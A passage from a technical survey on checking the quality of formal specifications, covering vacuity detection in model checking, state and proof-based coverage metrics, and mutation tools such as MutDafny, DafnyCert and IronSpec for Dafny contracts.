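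Armoni and colleagues chose this definition over two alternatives. One was to keep IBM's definition, in which any formula may replace the part, and apply it to all occurrences together. They knew of no general algorithm for that, and the verdict can depend on parts of the system unrelated to the rule. In a system with one state, where the alarm is always on, every formula about the future has the same truth value at every step. So "if ψ′ now, then ψ′ next" holds for every ψ′, and the alarm rule counts as vacuous. If the system also has an unrelated blinking light, replacing `alarm` by `light` gives a formula that fails, so the rule is no longer vacuous, although the alarm has not changed.

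The other alternative was to attach the values of x to the states of the model instead of to moments in a run. This also makes the verdict sensitive to unrelated changes. Deciding it is co-NP-complete in the size of the model, so every known algorithm can need time exponential in the number of states. Because models often have millions of states, this version was considered impractical.

Trace vacuity doesn't make the occurrence-by-occurrence test redundant. If `alarm` never goes on, the rule "once on, `alarm` stays on" holds trivially. Trace vacuity still reports that `alarm` matters, because x, which replaces it, can take values that break the rule. The occurrence-by-occurrence test detects the vacuous pass, because replacing only the second occurrence of `alarm` with `false` gives "`alarm` is never on", which holds. Armoni and colleagues recommend running both.

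### Formulas about branching futures

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that replacement along a run can give unstable verdicts for branching formulas. One of their examples is AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p), which states that from every state, p has the same value in all the next states. Intuitively, this formula always depends on p. But in a system whose only state is followed by itself, each moment has exactly one successor, so either AX p or AX ¬p holds whatever value replaces p there. The check therefore reports that p makes no difference.

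The verdict can change if the same system is drawn with two identical states, each of which can be followed by itself or the other. No temporal formula can distinguish the two drawings. But in the second drawing, x can be true in one state and false in the other, so the formula fails and the check reports that p matters.

Bisimulation vacuity counts a part of a formula as irrelevant only if the formula still passes whatever replaces that part, both in the model and in every other model with the same behaviour. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on how the model is drawn, on unrelated signals, or on which operators the logic includes. It also doesn't change when the system is combined with an independent component. A formula can fail vacuously too, if no replacement for some part could make it pass.

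In general, deciding whether a pass is vacuous takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL, the most common branching-time logic, and doubly exponential time for CTL*. This is because a very simple model places no constraint on the replaced part of the formula. Checking for a vacuous pass on such a model therefore amounts to checking whether the formula is true of every system, which is already a hard problem.

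Vacuous passes are easier to detect for most rules that engineers write. If all occurrences of a part have the same polarity, every definition described so far gives the same answer, which can be found by replacing the part with a constant. If a formula quantifies only over all runs, ordinary model checking can detect a vacuous pass even when a part repeats with mixed polarity. The hard cases are formulas that both require certain runs to exist and repeat a part with mixed polarity. Counting negations does not identify every easy formula, and Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that a general test for easy formulas would be about as hard as the problem it was meant to avoid.

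Work on defining vacuity continued. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) gives an algorithm for deciding vacuity that works on automata describing infinite runs, and reports that it is efficient on real-world examples. *Timed Vacuity* extends the idea to real-time systems, where the part of the specification under test may be a time limit, such as the five seconds in "an acknowledgement must come within five seconds".

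### What the check costs on real designs

Armoni and colleagues built both tests into one of Intel's verification environments and timed them on seven properties of processor designs. Forecast, an exhaustive model checker, first verified each property and then checked all the replacement formulas.

| Property | Replacements checked | Parts with no effect | Time for the property (seconds) | Time for all replacements (seconds) |
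|---|---|---|---|---|
| check internal sig | 5 | 1 | 1,936 | 2,051 |
| lsd indication | 17 | 5 | 1,699 | 2,265 |
| directive | 4 | 0 | 611 | 16,132 |
| forbidden start | 2 | 0 | 532 | 1,859 |
| nested start | 22 | 13 | 737 | 11,017 |
| pilot session | 129 | unknown, at most 16 | 5,429 | timed out after 67,126 |
| new code | 31 | 1 | 1,265 | 1,765 |

The number of replacement formulas is a poor predictor of checking time. For *new code*, Forecast checked 31 replacements in about 1.4 times the time it needed for the original property. For *directive*, checking only four took 26 times as long as checking the original. Checking many formulas together can be much faster than checking them one by one, but a single replacement can take far longer than the original property. The times were measured on a Pentium 4, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

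Engineers hope that the replacement formulas fail, so a tool that is good at finding failures suits this check. Thunder, Intel's second model checker, searches for a violation within a limited number of steps. It refuted all four replacements for *directive* in 25 seconds, while Forecast had taken about four and a half hours. But Thunder can't confirm that a replacement holds. On *nested start*, it searched runs of up to 70 steps over eight hours and failed to refute 18 replacements. Forecast showed that only 13 of the 18 replaced parts have no effect, so treating the other five as vacuous would have been a mistake.

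A tool can also skip some replacements. If the positive part `p ∧ q` matters, then so do `p` and `q`, because replacing either by `false` makes the whole conjunction false. Likewise, if `AX ack` matters, so does `ack`. When the model checker cannot handle even the remaining replacements, Intel's engineers choose the parts they think important and check those by hand, which is close to the older practice.

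Testing only individual propositions shows whether a pass is vacuous in the fewest runs, but the explanation may be hard to follow. One Intel rule restricted when a certain condition could hold at two consecutive steps, and it passed vacuously because an incorrect assumption about the environment had fixed one of the signals at `false`. The replacement formula for the whole condition made the mistake easy to see, while the formula for a single signal deep inside the condition was much harder to read. Armoni and colleagues therefore start with the largest parts of a formula and move to smaller ones only where the larger part matters. In the worst case this doubles the number of runs.

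### Which alarms point to a mistake

The best-known evidence that vacuity matters in practice comes from IBM. Beer and colleagues reported that, in their experience, about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Combined with their 10% figure for witnesses, this means that for every 100 specifications on a new design, a model checker that reports only "passed" would miss about 20 trivial passes and up to eight more faults that reading witnesses could expose among the other 80.

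Both figures summarise one group's experience with hardware in the 1990s. Armoni and colleagues quote the 20% figure in 2003, and Gurfinkel and Chechik quote it again in 2010, without adding a newer rate of their own. Intel's table comes closest to a second count, with at least four of its seven properties containing a part that has no effect. But its authors chose those properties to illustrate running times, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often vacuity occurs. They also do not report how many of the alarms led to a correction.

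They report more mixed results from the alarms than IBM does. The check helped mostly when engineers had removed something important while cutting down a model, or adding assumptions, to make it small enough to verify. In other cases it found only redundant parts of the specification. They leave users to decide which alarms to ignore.

Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah went further in *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007). They wrote that users do not regard all the vacuities found in practice as problems, and that some of the newer definitions take a long time to check. A user might therefore wait hours for a result of no interest. Ben-David had also co-written the IBM paper, so this partly revised her own group's earlier view.

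Temporal antecedent failure is a narrower kind of vacuity that extends antecedent failure to triggers that unfold over time. The rule AG(request → AX(grant → AX data)) requires data one step after any grant that comes one step after a request. Suppose requests and grants both occur, but a grant never comes one step after a request. Checking only that `request` occurs finds nothing wrong, yet the model checker never has to look for data. A temporal antecedent failure means that the system never meets all the rule's conditions in sequence, so the final requirement is never tested.

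An acknowledgement signal that is always on is not this kind of failure. Requests occur and the model checker examines the acknowledgement after each one, even though the result would be the same without the request.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) give a fuller account in *Vacuity in practice*. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. They detect it using the automaton that the model checker already builds for the property, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks what the property still requires. In their experiments, this increased total running time negligibly, and the tool can also explain why the failure occurs. However, it does not report parts of the property that are irrelevant for other reasons, and some of those are real mistakes.

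The two claims of "always" conflict less than they seem to. The IBM figure concerns first runs on new designs, when environments are often wrong and triggers often never occur, while later users also met alarms on mature specifications and from broader checks. The original IBM method also handled fewer kinds of formula, which probably meant fewer alarms that users dismiss. People may also disagree about what counts as a problem. Someone who wants every clause to have an effect sees a redundant clause as a fault in the specification, but someone who wrote the same rules for several versions of a device sees it as a harmless precaution.

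A reviewer of somebody else's specification needs an explanation for any trigger that never occurs, or any later condition that no run reaches, before relying on the proof. Other irrelevant parts are better raised with the author as questions. In the busy-signal example, the reviewer would ask whether the real device can ever take more than one step to answer.

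## Measuring how much of the system a specification constrains

A device can satisfy the request rule, AG(request → AX ack), and still send acknowledgements that weren't requested. Vacuity detection misses this because it changes only the formula. To measure coverage, a tool instead makes one small change to the system and checks it against the same specification. If the specification still holds, it doesn't constrain the part that changed.

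In software testing, coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute. A model checker explores every reachable state whatever the formula is, so by this measure every formula would score 100%. *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (Hoskote, Kam and colleagues, 1999) therefore proposed a measure that depends on the formula.

### Flipping one signal in one state

The engineer picks a signal whose correctness the specification should guarantee, called the observed signal. To test a state, the tool flips the signal there, from true to false or from false to true, and leaves its value in all other states unchanged. The state is covered for that signal if the specification now fails. Then

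coverage = (number of reachable states covered for the signal ÷ number of reachable states) × 100%

For several rules together, a state counts if at least one of them covers it.

In the three-state request system, `ack` is true only in the acknowledging state. We can flip `ack` in each state in turn and check both the request rule and a "no-request rule", AG(¬request → AX ¬ack), which forbids an acknowledgement unless a request came one step earlier.

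| State in which `ack` is flipped | Request rule | No-request rule |
|---|---|---|
| idle | holds | fails |
| requesting | holds | fails |
| acknowledging | fails | holds |

The request rule passes non-vacuously, but on its own it covers only one of the three states. It would still hold if the device acknowledged while idle or in the middle of a request. Adding the no-request rule raises coverage to all three states.

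The faulty device, which has an extra arrow from idle to acknowledging, also scores 33% on the request rule, so the percentage does not distinguish it from the correct device. But an engineer who looks at the uncovered states can come up with the no-request rule, which the faulty device violates.

Hoskote's patent on the method, *Property coverage in formal verification* (2002), describes the same sequence of events on a real design. He measured coverage on three circuits from a microprocessor.

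| Circuit and observed signal | Rules | Coverage | Time to verify (seconds) | Time to compute coverage (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority buffer, high-priority count | 5 | 100% | 59.28 | 60.41 |
| Priority buffer, low-priority count | 5 | 99.98% | 61.37 | 71.26 |
| Circular queue, wrap bit | 5 | 60.08% | 8.3 | 7.46 |
| Circular queue, full signal | 2 | 100% | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Circular queue, empty signal | 2 | 100% | 1.51 | 1.55 |
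| Pipeline, output | 8 | 74.36% | 3.58 | 7.42 |

The only bug he reports was found by closing the smallest coverage gap, the 0.02% missing for the low-priority count. That gap was the case where the buffer is empty and low-priority entries arrive. The engineers wrote a rule that the buffer must store those entries, and the rule failed because the design was wrong. They would have missed this bug if they had stopped at 99% coverage.

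The wrap bit, which changes each time a pointer passes the end of the queue, had a much larger coverage gap but no bug. Adding three more rules did not close the gap. The tool then printed a run leading to an uncovered state, which showed that no rule checked the bit when the write pointer wrapped around during a stall. One more rule brought coverage to 100%.

### Computing coverage without checking every flip

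Checking each flip separately takes one run of the model checker per state. For a model with a million states, that means a million runs. Hoskote's algorithm avoids this by following the formula from the outside in, keeping track of the states to which each part applies. For the request rule it works like this:

1. Start with the initial state, *idle*.
2. AG applies to every reachable state, so take all three.
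3. The condition `request` keeps only *requesting*.
4. AX moves to the successors, which leaves *acknowledging*.
5. Keep the states where changing `ack` would make the remaining part, `ack`, false. That leaves *acknowledging*, the covered state.

The algorithm has the same order of complexity as model checking. On the circuits above, it took 0.9 to 2.1 times as long as verification. It accepts only formulas about all runs, and it can't handle an "or" between two temporal formulas. *Dos and don'ts of CTL state coverage estimation* (Jayakumar, Purandare and Somenzi, 2003) extended it to a larger set of formulas.

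The shortcut sometimes differs from the flip definition, as Hoskote intended. Suppose we check "p until q" on a run where p and q are both true at two successive steps. Flipping q at either step leaves the formula true, because q still holds at the other. Neither step counts as covered under the flip definition, so a sensible formula can have zero coverage. Hoskote's algorithm credits the first step at which q is true, since that is where an engineer would say the formula was satisfied.

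*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* compares this to a standard puzzle about causes, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. One rock breaks the bottle, and most people call that throw the cause, even though the other rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

The drawback of Hoskote's choice is that the score depends on how the formula is written. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001), point out that the algorithm counts every state where q is true as covered by the tautology "q → q". In the request system, AG(ack → ack) would therefore cover one of the three states, the same as the request rule, although it constrains nothing. A vacuity check would catch this example, which is a reason to run one before measuring coverage.

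Chockler and colleagues keep the flip definition but reduce the computation it requires. One of their algorithms finds, in a single computation, all pairs of states (s, t) such that the formula holds in s after a flip in t. This doubles the number of variables the model checker must handle.

Their other algorithm divides the states into two halves and treats the signal as unknown throughout one half. If the formula is still true, no state in that half is covered, and the tool can drop the whole half. Otherwise it divides the half again, reusing the work already done. Averaged over random values of the signal, the running time grows with the size of the model times the logarithm of that size. For a million states, that is on the order of 20 model-checking runs instead of a million.

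In a later paper, *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues judged neither algorithm attractive, because one needs too many variables and the other needs new software. They instead used a computation that many model checkers already do. To verify a formula, such a tool combines the system with a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the formula, and confirms that it accepts no run of the system. Along the way, the tool computes which combined states are reachable and from which ones the automaton could go on to accept. A flip matters if it lets the automaton move from a reachable state to one from which it can accept. The tool can use the two stored sets to find every state where a flip matters, without starting again.

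### What counts as one change

A system usually visits a state many times, and a flip can apply to all visits or to one. Suppose a system has a single state, where q is true, and stays in it forever. The rule "q is true at some point" fails if we flip q on every visit but holds if we flip it once. The rule "q never changes" gives the opposite results. Chockler and colleagues call the two measures structure coverage (every visit) and node coverage (one visit), and prove that neither set of covered states always contains the other. The set for tree coverage, which allows flips on any selection of visits, contains both.

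Even tree coverage misses a gap in the request system's specification. Both rules constrain only steps that follow another step, so neither constrains the first moment of a run. A device that sends an acknowledgement as soon as someone switches it on therefore satisfies both rules. The idle state still counts as covered, because a false acknowledgement on a later visit to it would break the no-request rule.

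Chockler and colleagues argued in 2001 that coverage makes no sense for input signals, since the environment sets them and the system must handle every value. If another device sends the requests, a low score for `request` is no reason to write more rules. They also suggested a coarser change, fixing a control signal to true or to false in the entire circuit. If the specification still holds, the signal isn't needed to satisfy it.

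Redundancy produces false alarms. When any one of several requests is enough to satisfy a rule, changing a single request never breaks the rule, so all of them look uncovered. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) proposes counting an element as covered if changing it would break the rule once some other changes had been made. Each request would then count as covered, but the tool would have to consider combinations of changes, which far outnumber single changes.

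Low coverage can also mean that the system contains parts it doesn't need, or that a signal's value is irrelevant in some states. Hoskote's method lets the engineer list these "don't care" states and leaves them out of the coverage percentage. A careless list raises the percentage without adding any rules to the specification, so a reviewer should read the list along with the specification.

### Vacuity and coverage as two sides of one idea

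In both checks, a proof that still succeeds after a change is a warning sign. Kupferman argued in her 2006 survey that one analysis can serve for both. Kupferman, Li and Seshia developed a general theory of such changes in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (2008).

In the request system, each coverage test is equivalent to a replacement in the formula. For example, flipping `ack` in the acknowledging state gives the same result as leaving the system alone and replacing `ack` in the formula with "`ack`, except in the acknowledging state, where it has the opposite value". The vacuity check for `ack` uses a stronger replacement, `false`, and a rule that still holds after that replacement also holds after every flip.

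A signal that makes no difference to a rule therefore has zero coverage. For example, `ack` has zero coverage when the arrow from idle to requesting is missing (0 of 1 reachable states), as does `request` when the acknowledgement signal is always on (0 of 3). But a signal with zero coverage can still matter to a rule. If q is true in two states on every run, it has zero coverage for "eventually q". Yet replacing q with `false` breaks the formula, so the formula does not pass vacuously.

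Kupferman and colleagues use relations like this one between changes to improve specifications. If a stronger version of a formula still holds, it can replace the original. But an engineer has to read the stronger version before adopting it, because it may turn a fault into a requirement, as AG ¬request does when it replaces the request rule in the device with the missing arrow. Kupferman and colleagues also apply the theory to fault-tolerant circuits, where the specification is meant to hold despite a fault, so a change that leaves it true may be evidence that the protection works.

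The two checks can also be combined. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003), Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi measure coverage by deleting parts of a design, much as testers check whether some test runs each line of code. Deleting a part only removes behaviours, so any rule about all runs that held before still holds, and every part would look uncovered. They therefore check whether the rule now holds *vacuously*. For example, if we delete the requesting state, the request rule still passes, but only because its trigger never occurs, so the combined test counts that state as covered.

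### Comparing the system with everything the specification allows

In another approach from 1999, a tool builds a model, called a tableau, that contains every behaviour the specification allows, and compares it with the system. Any behaviour in the tableau that the system lacks is a possible gap in the specification.

For the two rules of the request system, this comparison would find the acknowledgement at the first moment, which flipping missed. It would also find runs with requests at two successive steps. The rules allow these runs, but the device's model doesn't, because it always goes from requesting to acknowledging, where `request` is false. If the real environment can send requests back to back, the model is incomplete. Otherwise, the difference may reflect a fact about the environment that the rules don't need to include.

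Chockler and colleagues object in their 2001 paper that the method is too strict. A system passes only if it matches the tableau exactly, whereas engineers want a specification to leave out most details of the design. The running time is also exponential in the length of the specification, and the method handles only safety properties over all runs. The strictness may suit a small controller whose rules should fix its behaviour completely.

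### Counting the parts that the proof used

Measures that repeatedly change a model and analyse it again take a lot of computation. In *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification*, Heimdahl, Ghassabani and colleagues (2017) instead count the parts of the model that a successful proof needed.

The technique builds on *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016). A model checker can prove a safety property by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it. A solver proves both claims from the model's equations and reports which equations it used, as it does for Dafny's warnings about contradictory assumptions. The tool then tries to shrink that list to a minimal set, called an inductive validity core.

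We can write the request system as six parts:

1. The device starts in idle.
2. Idle leads to idle or requesting.
3. Requesting leads to acknowledging.
4. Acknowledging leads to idle.
5. `request` is true in requesting only.
6. `ack` is true in acknowledging only.

The proof of the request rule uses parts 3, 5 and 6, so its coverage is 50%. The proof of the no-request rule uses parts 2, 4, 5 and 6. Together the proofs use every part except the first, so neither rule depends on the device's initial state. As before, the specification allows an acknowledgement at power-on, which a third rule requiring `¬ack` at the first step would exclude.

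| Measure | Request rule only | Both rules | Gap left with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping `ack` | 1 of 3 states | 3 of 3 states | none reported |
| Comparison with the tableau | no percentage | no percentage | acknowledgement at the start; successive requests |
| Parts used in the proof | 3 of 6 parts | 5 of 6 parts | starting state |

Proof-based coverage can also miss unconstrained behavior, depending on the size of the parts. The request rule requires only half of part 6, that `ack` is true in the acknowledging state. It does not require `ack` to be false elsewhere, but part 6 still counts as fully used. Flipping `ack` in the idle state shows that the rule does not constrain that value, because the rule still holds.

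A property can also have several proofs that use different parts of the system, so the score may depend on which proof the solver finds. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore benchmarked the variety of the cores they obtained, as well as speed and minimality.

Later work applies the method outside its original setting. In *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, Todorov, Taha and Boulanger combine validity cores with changes to the model. They work on Simulink and SCADE models, which engineers use to design control software, and want to know whether the properties cover enough of the model for certification. *ProofPulse* (2026) offers interactive analysis of proof coverage for Dafny programs.

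### What hardware teams measure

Hardware teams mostly report figures similar to those from simulation. According to *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026), the most common metric is checker coverage, which includes line, expression and toggle coverage. Line coverage is the percentage of statements in the hardware code that the tool has proved reachable and that the properties exercise. It also helps to find antecedent failures, because the related lines can remain uncovered when an assumption about the environment is so strict that a rule's trigger never occurs.

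This is a weaker test than flipping, because a property can exercise a statement without depending on its result. Commercial tools therefore also offer measures based on proofs. They start with the cone of influence, all the logic that could affect the signals in a property, then narrow it to the "proof core", the part sufficient for the proof. According to *Formal Verification Coverage Metrics For Circuit Design Properties*, a patent on such measures, a low figure is a sign that the design needs more properties.

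Chip makers also use measures that work by changing the design. *Qualification of formal properties for productive automotive microcontroller verification* describes trials of two commercial tools, OneSpin's Quantify and Synopsys's Certitude, on parts of new car microcontrollers. Quantify computes line and branch coverage for a set of formal properties. Certitude was originally a tool for judging simulation tests. *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking*, by Busch at Infineon, presents an automated method that he says can handle the company's largest formally verified designs. It is meant partly to meet sign-off criteria, the conditions a design must satisfy before the team declares verification finished.

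A common scale lets a team combine formal and simulation results. *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology* reports that a team signed off a complex block using formal verification alone and judged the quality at least as good as with simulation. The team was assessing its own project, and its judgment is little help in estimating how many bugs remain at a given coverage percentage.

Hoskote recommends 100% coverage for every main output and every significant internal signal. Chockler and colleagues doubted in 2001 that high coverage should be a goal, because a specification that fixes every signal in every state nearly duplicates the design. Each position makes sense for some signals. An acknowledgement that other devices act on should have a rule for every state, while an internal counter may not need one.

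### Full coverage with the wrong rule

Coverage compares the specification with the system as built, so it can miss an error they share. Suppose the acknowledgement signal is stuck on, and someone reads the design and writes the rule AG ack. The device satisfies the rule, and flipping `ack` in any state breaks it, so coverage is three of three. The pass isn't vacuous either, even though both the device and the rule are wrong.

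The risk grows when an engineer or an AI agent writes rules to close coverage gaps, because the easiest rule to add is one that describes what the design already does. The engineers in Hoskote's priority buffer example knew that the buffer should store the entries. If they had instead copied the observed behaviour into the new rule, coverage would have reached 100% with the bug still in place.

Measures that alter the model or count its parts cannot detect a component the model lacks. Suppose a device should withhold acknowledgements during a power fault, but the model has no signal for power faults. No state or equation represents the omission, so every such measure can return 100%. A tableau would not help either unless the specification mentioned power faults.

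*Design Intent Coverage Revisited* defines coverage by comparing a global specification for the whole system with separate specifications for its components, without using an implementation. The component specifications have full coverage if every run that breaks a global rule also breaks at least one component rule.

Suppose a relay forwards requests to a responder, and a global rule requires an acknowledgement within two steps. The responder's rule requires it to acknowledge one step after the relay forwards a request, but no rule requires the relay to forward anything. A run in which the relay drops a request breaks the global rule but no component rule, so the check reports a gap before anyone has built the relay. The check would report a gap for the power fault only if the global specification defined what the device should do during one.

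## Changing the program or the specification and seeing what still passes

Coverage tools for hardware alter a state model and check the same rules again. A similar method for programs with contracts comes from software testing, where engineers put small faults into copies of a program, called mutants, to see whether the tests detect them. To evaluate a specification, a tool runs the verifier on each mutant instead of running the tests. If the verifier accepts a mutant, the specification allows its behaviour, and a person can decide whether it should.

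Researchers have also made such changes by hand. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, which keeps copies of a service on several machines. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, *DafnyCert*, 2026). Fonseca's team disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the patched system still verified.

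### Changing the program

Suppose the maximum program stores the first element of the list in `best` and then runs `if x > best { best := x }` for each later element x. This table shows the verifier's result for four mutants under each of the three contracts, assuming each proof contains only the loop invariants it needs.

| Change to the program | Result for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | Non-negative contract | Upper-bound contract | Exact contract |
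|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Delete the `if` statement | 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `best := x` becomes `best := best + x` | 7 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 5 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the verifier rejects, here 0%, 50% and 75%. Even the exact contract can't reach 100%, because the mutant with `>=` returns the right answer for every list. A mutant that always behaves like the original is called an equivalent mutant, and we learn nothing about the contract when it survives.

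In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automate this for Dafny. Their tool has 40 mutation operators, each a rule for one kind of small change. They collected 147 operators from mutation tools for other languages, dropped those that don't work in Dafny or always produce equivalent mutants, and merged duplicates, which left 30. They derived the other ten by reading 1,475 commits whose messages suggested bug fixes, taken from 112 public Dafny projects. One of these ten swaps two arguments of a call, and another replaces a variable with a different one of the same type.

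MutDafny runs as a plug-in inside Dafny. It scans the program for places where an operator applies, makes one change per mutant, and passes each mutant to Dafny. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Killed*: the verifier rejects the mutant.
- *Alive*: the verifier accepts it.
- *Invalid*: the mutant isn't a legal Dafny program, so it never reaches the verifier.
- *Timed out*: the verifier reaches no answer within its limit, 20 seconds by default.

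The score leaves out invalid and timed-out mutants:

mutation score = killed ÷ (killed + alive)

Amaral and colleagues' main example is a method that should return the elements two arrays share. Its contract doesn't require the result to contain the shared elements, which is the same flaw as in the GPT-4 contract that Lahiri discusses. Deleting the `if` block that adds elements to the result makes the method always return an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it.

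As before, the repair replaces "if" with "if and only if" in the postcondition. The loop also needs a new invariant, which requires every shared element the loop has passed to be in the result. Dafny reasons about a loop only through its invariants, so without this one it couldn't prove the stronger postcondition even for the correct method. With both changes, Dafny rejects the mutant.

A verifier can also kill a mutant for reasons unrelated to the contract. Some changes to a loop stop Dafny from proving that the loop ends, whatever the method returns. Loop invariants can also cause a kill, because MutDafny leaves them in the mutants and counts them as part of the specification. Suppose the maximum program has the non-negative contract, but its author also wrote the invariant "`best` is an element of the list". The verifier rejects the mutant that returns 7, although the contract allows 7.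 This kill raises the mutation score, so the contract that callers rely on looks stronger than it is.

### What the survivors turned out to be

Amaral and colleagues ran MutDafny on 794 programs. Most came from DafnyBench, a public collection, and 51 files came from Amazon's encryption toolkit and a verified model of the Ethereum virtual machine. The tool generated 118,458 mutants, about 2.7 per line of code. Dafny killed 76,517 and accepted 30,459, while 10,996 were invalid and 486 timed out. Each program took 22 minutes on average.

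The average program scored 82%, but the score for all the mutants counted together was 72%, so programs with many mutants tended to score worse. About half of the methods and functions have no postcondition, and 19,424 of the surviving mutants came from changes to such code, so neither figure shows how many specifications are too weak. Some of these mutants may still indicate a weak specification for a method that calls the changed code.

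The other 11,035 survivors were in methods with postconditions. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected the 284 such survivors in them, which took one person eight hours.

| Verdict on the survivor | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original | 157 | 55% |
| Unresolved | 50 | 18% |

The 77 useful survivors traced back to five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. Three concerned shared or missing elements of two arrays, and all three accepted an empty list. The fourth, for a method that inserts a value into a binary search tree, required the output to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that returns the old tree unchanged would pass. The fifth was for a method that should add up the common divisors of two numbers. It required only that no common divisor exceed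 the result, which a sum that leaves out some of the divisors can also satisfy.

Earlier work had already found three of the five weaknesses. But four of these programs came from a single study, and manual inspection in that study had found the weakness in only one of them.

The share of survivors that are equivalent depends on how good the specification is. If a contract allows exactly one output for each input, every survivor must be equivalent, because any mutant that changed an output would fail to verify. The author of such a contract therefore has to read a list made up entirely of false alarms. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so someone who understands the code has to check each survivor. At the pace of the sample, checking all 11,035 survivors would take more than 300 hours.

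Some operators mostly add survivors to read. Mutants made by swapping two neighbouring statements survived 60% of the time, since the order of two unrelated statements makes no difference, but they accounted for only two of the 77 useful survivors. The most productive operators replaced an expression with a fixed value or a variable with another variable, and their mutants survived only 20% to 25% of the time. A high survival rate therefore doesn't show that an operator is worth running.

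A specification can also score well despite a serious gap. The contract for the shared-elements method allows a result that is always empty, yet only two mutants exposed this weakness. A reviewer who accepts any specification above a threshold, say 80%, could miss such a fault.

### Running the survivors

A surviving mutant matters if it returns a different output from the original program on some permitted input. DafnyCert, by Silva and colleagues, two of whom also built MutDafny, searches for such an input. It first tries to prove that no difference is possible. It generates a small method that calls the original twice with the same input, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's contract, so a proof shows that the contract allows only one output for each input.

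If the proof fails, DafnyCert generates mutants and runs each one that still verifies alongside the original on up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition. When the outputs differ, it stores the mutant and the input in a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. In one such file, the method should calculate how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its contract requires only that the answer not be negative. A mutant whose whole body is `result := 0` therefore verifies, although the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

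DafnyCert settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically in 58 hours of computing time. It proved that 515 contracts allow only one output for each input, and for the other 3,055 it found programs that meet the contract but give different outputs. For most of the 340 methods it couldn't settle, the search found no permitted input or no input on which the programs differed, or the method needed a proof by induction that Dafny doesn't find unaided.

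Silva and colleagues call a contract weak whenever it admits more than one output, even if it is strong enough for its purpose. A contract for finding shared elements that accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4] is weak in their sense, even if the order doesn't matter. But if a task has only one right answer, a contract that admits two outputs must admit a wrong one. DafnyCert's results contradicted human annotators' labels on 20 of 218 contracts, 19 of which the annotators had called strong.

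These results can also be used to test measures that take less work, such as mutation score. DafnyCert has a mutation score but no certificate for 324 methods. Of these, 72 have contracts that allow only one output, but 61 of the 72 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Another 21 methods scored 100% although their contracts allow several outputs, because no operator produced a mutant that verified. Classifying a contract as strong only if it scores 100% did little better than chance on the 324 methods, the hard cases left after the automatic checks.

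Proof coverage had a similar problem. ProofPulse, the tool for Dafny, classed 805 contracts as strong because their proofs used every line of the program, but 393 of them allow more than one output.

Silva and colleagues ran every operator on 491 methods and looked for the set that exposed the same weak contracts with the fewest mutants. The operators included nine they had added after reading methods whose weaknesses MutDafny missed. One of the nine replaces the whole body of a method with default values, such as 0 or an empty list. This also removes the body's invariants, so these mutants can't be killed because of an invariant. The operator exposed 73% of the weak contracts that the full set did, with 0.6% of the mutants. Most of the contracts were machine-written ones for programming puzzles, so the operator may be less effective on specifications that experts have written carefully.

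A set of 12 mutation operators matched the full set using 23% of the mutants. With a time limit of five minutes per method, the smaller set found 402 weak contracts and the full set found 381, because the full set often ran out of time.

Another way to sort survivors is to run the project's existing tests on them. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, presents FAST, a tool that looks for code variants the specification accepts, then uses the tests to infer whether the developers left the gap on purpose. If a variant verifies but fails a test, the developers evidently cared about behaviour that the specification does not constrain. If it also passes the tests, it may be equivalent to the original code, or the tests may have the same gap.

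FAST generates variants of the code in two ways, depending on the size of the codebase. It either enumerates the possible changes one by one or searches by evolution, keeping promising variants and altering them further, as fuzzers do with test inputs.

Ji tried the tool on the Diem payment network and on s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It helped confirm 13 blind spots in Diem's specification, which the developers fixed, and 21 in s2n's. Three other reports on Diem were harmless. Both projects had test suites as well as formally verified code, and the method would help less on a project without good tests.

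### Changing the specification

A tool can also leave the program unchanged and make the specification stricter. If the program still verifies, it does more than the original specification requires, and someone can ask whether that extra behaviour was meant to be required. Kupferman and colleagues used the same reasoning for temporal formulas. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Dafny specifications of whole systems.

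If a sorting method's only postcondition is that each element of the output is at most as large as the next, IronSpec can mutate the postcondition by replacing "at most as large as" with "smaller than". A correct sorting method fails this stricter version, because sorting [1, 1, 2] leaves two equal neighbours, so IronSpec discards the mutant. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies both versions, so the mutant survives, which warns the developer that the method's behaviour is unexpectedly narrow.

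IronSpec's mutation operators replace a comparison, a logical connective, a variable name and so on, one at a time. Three filters then reduce the mutants:

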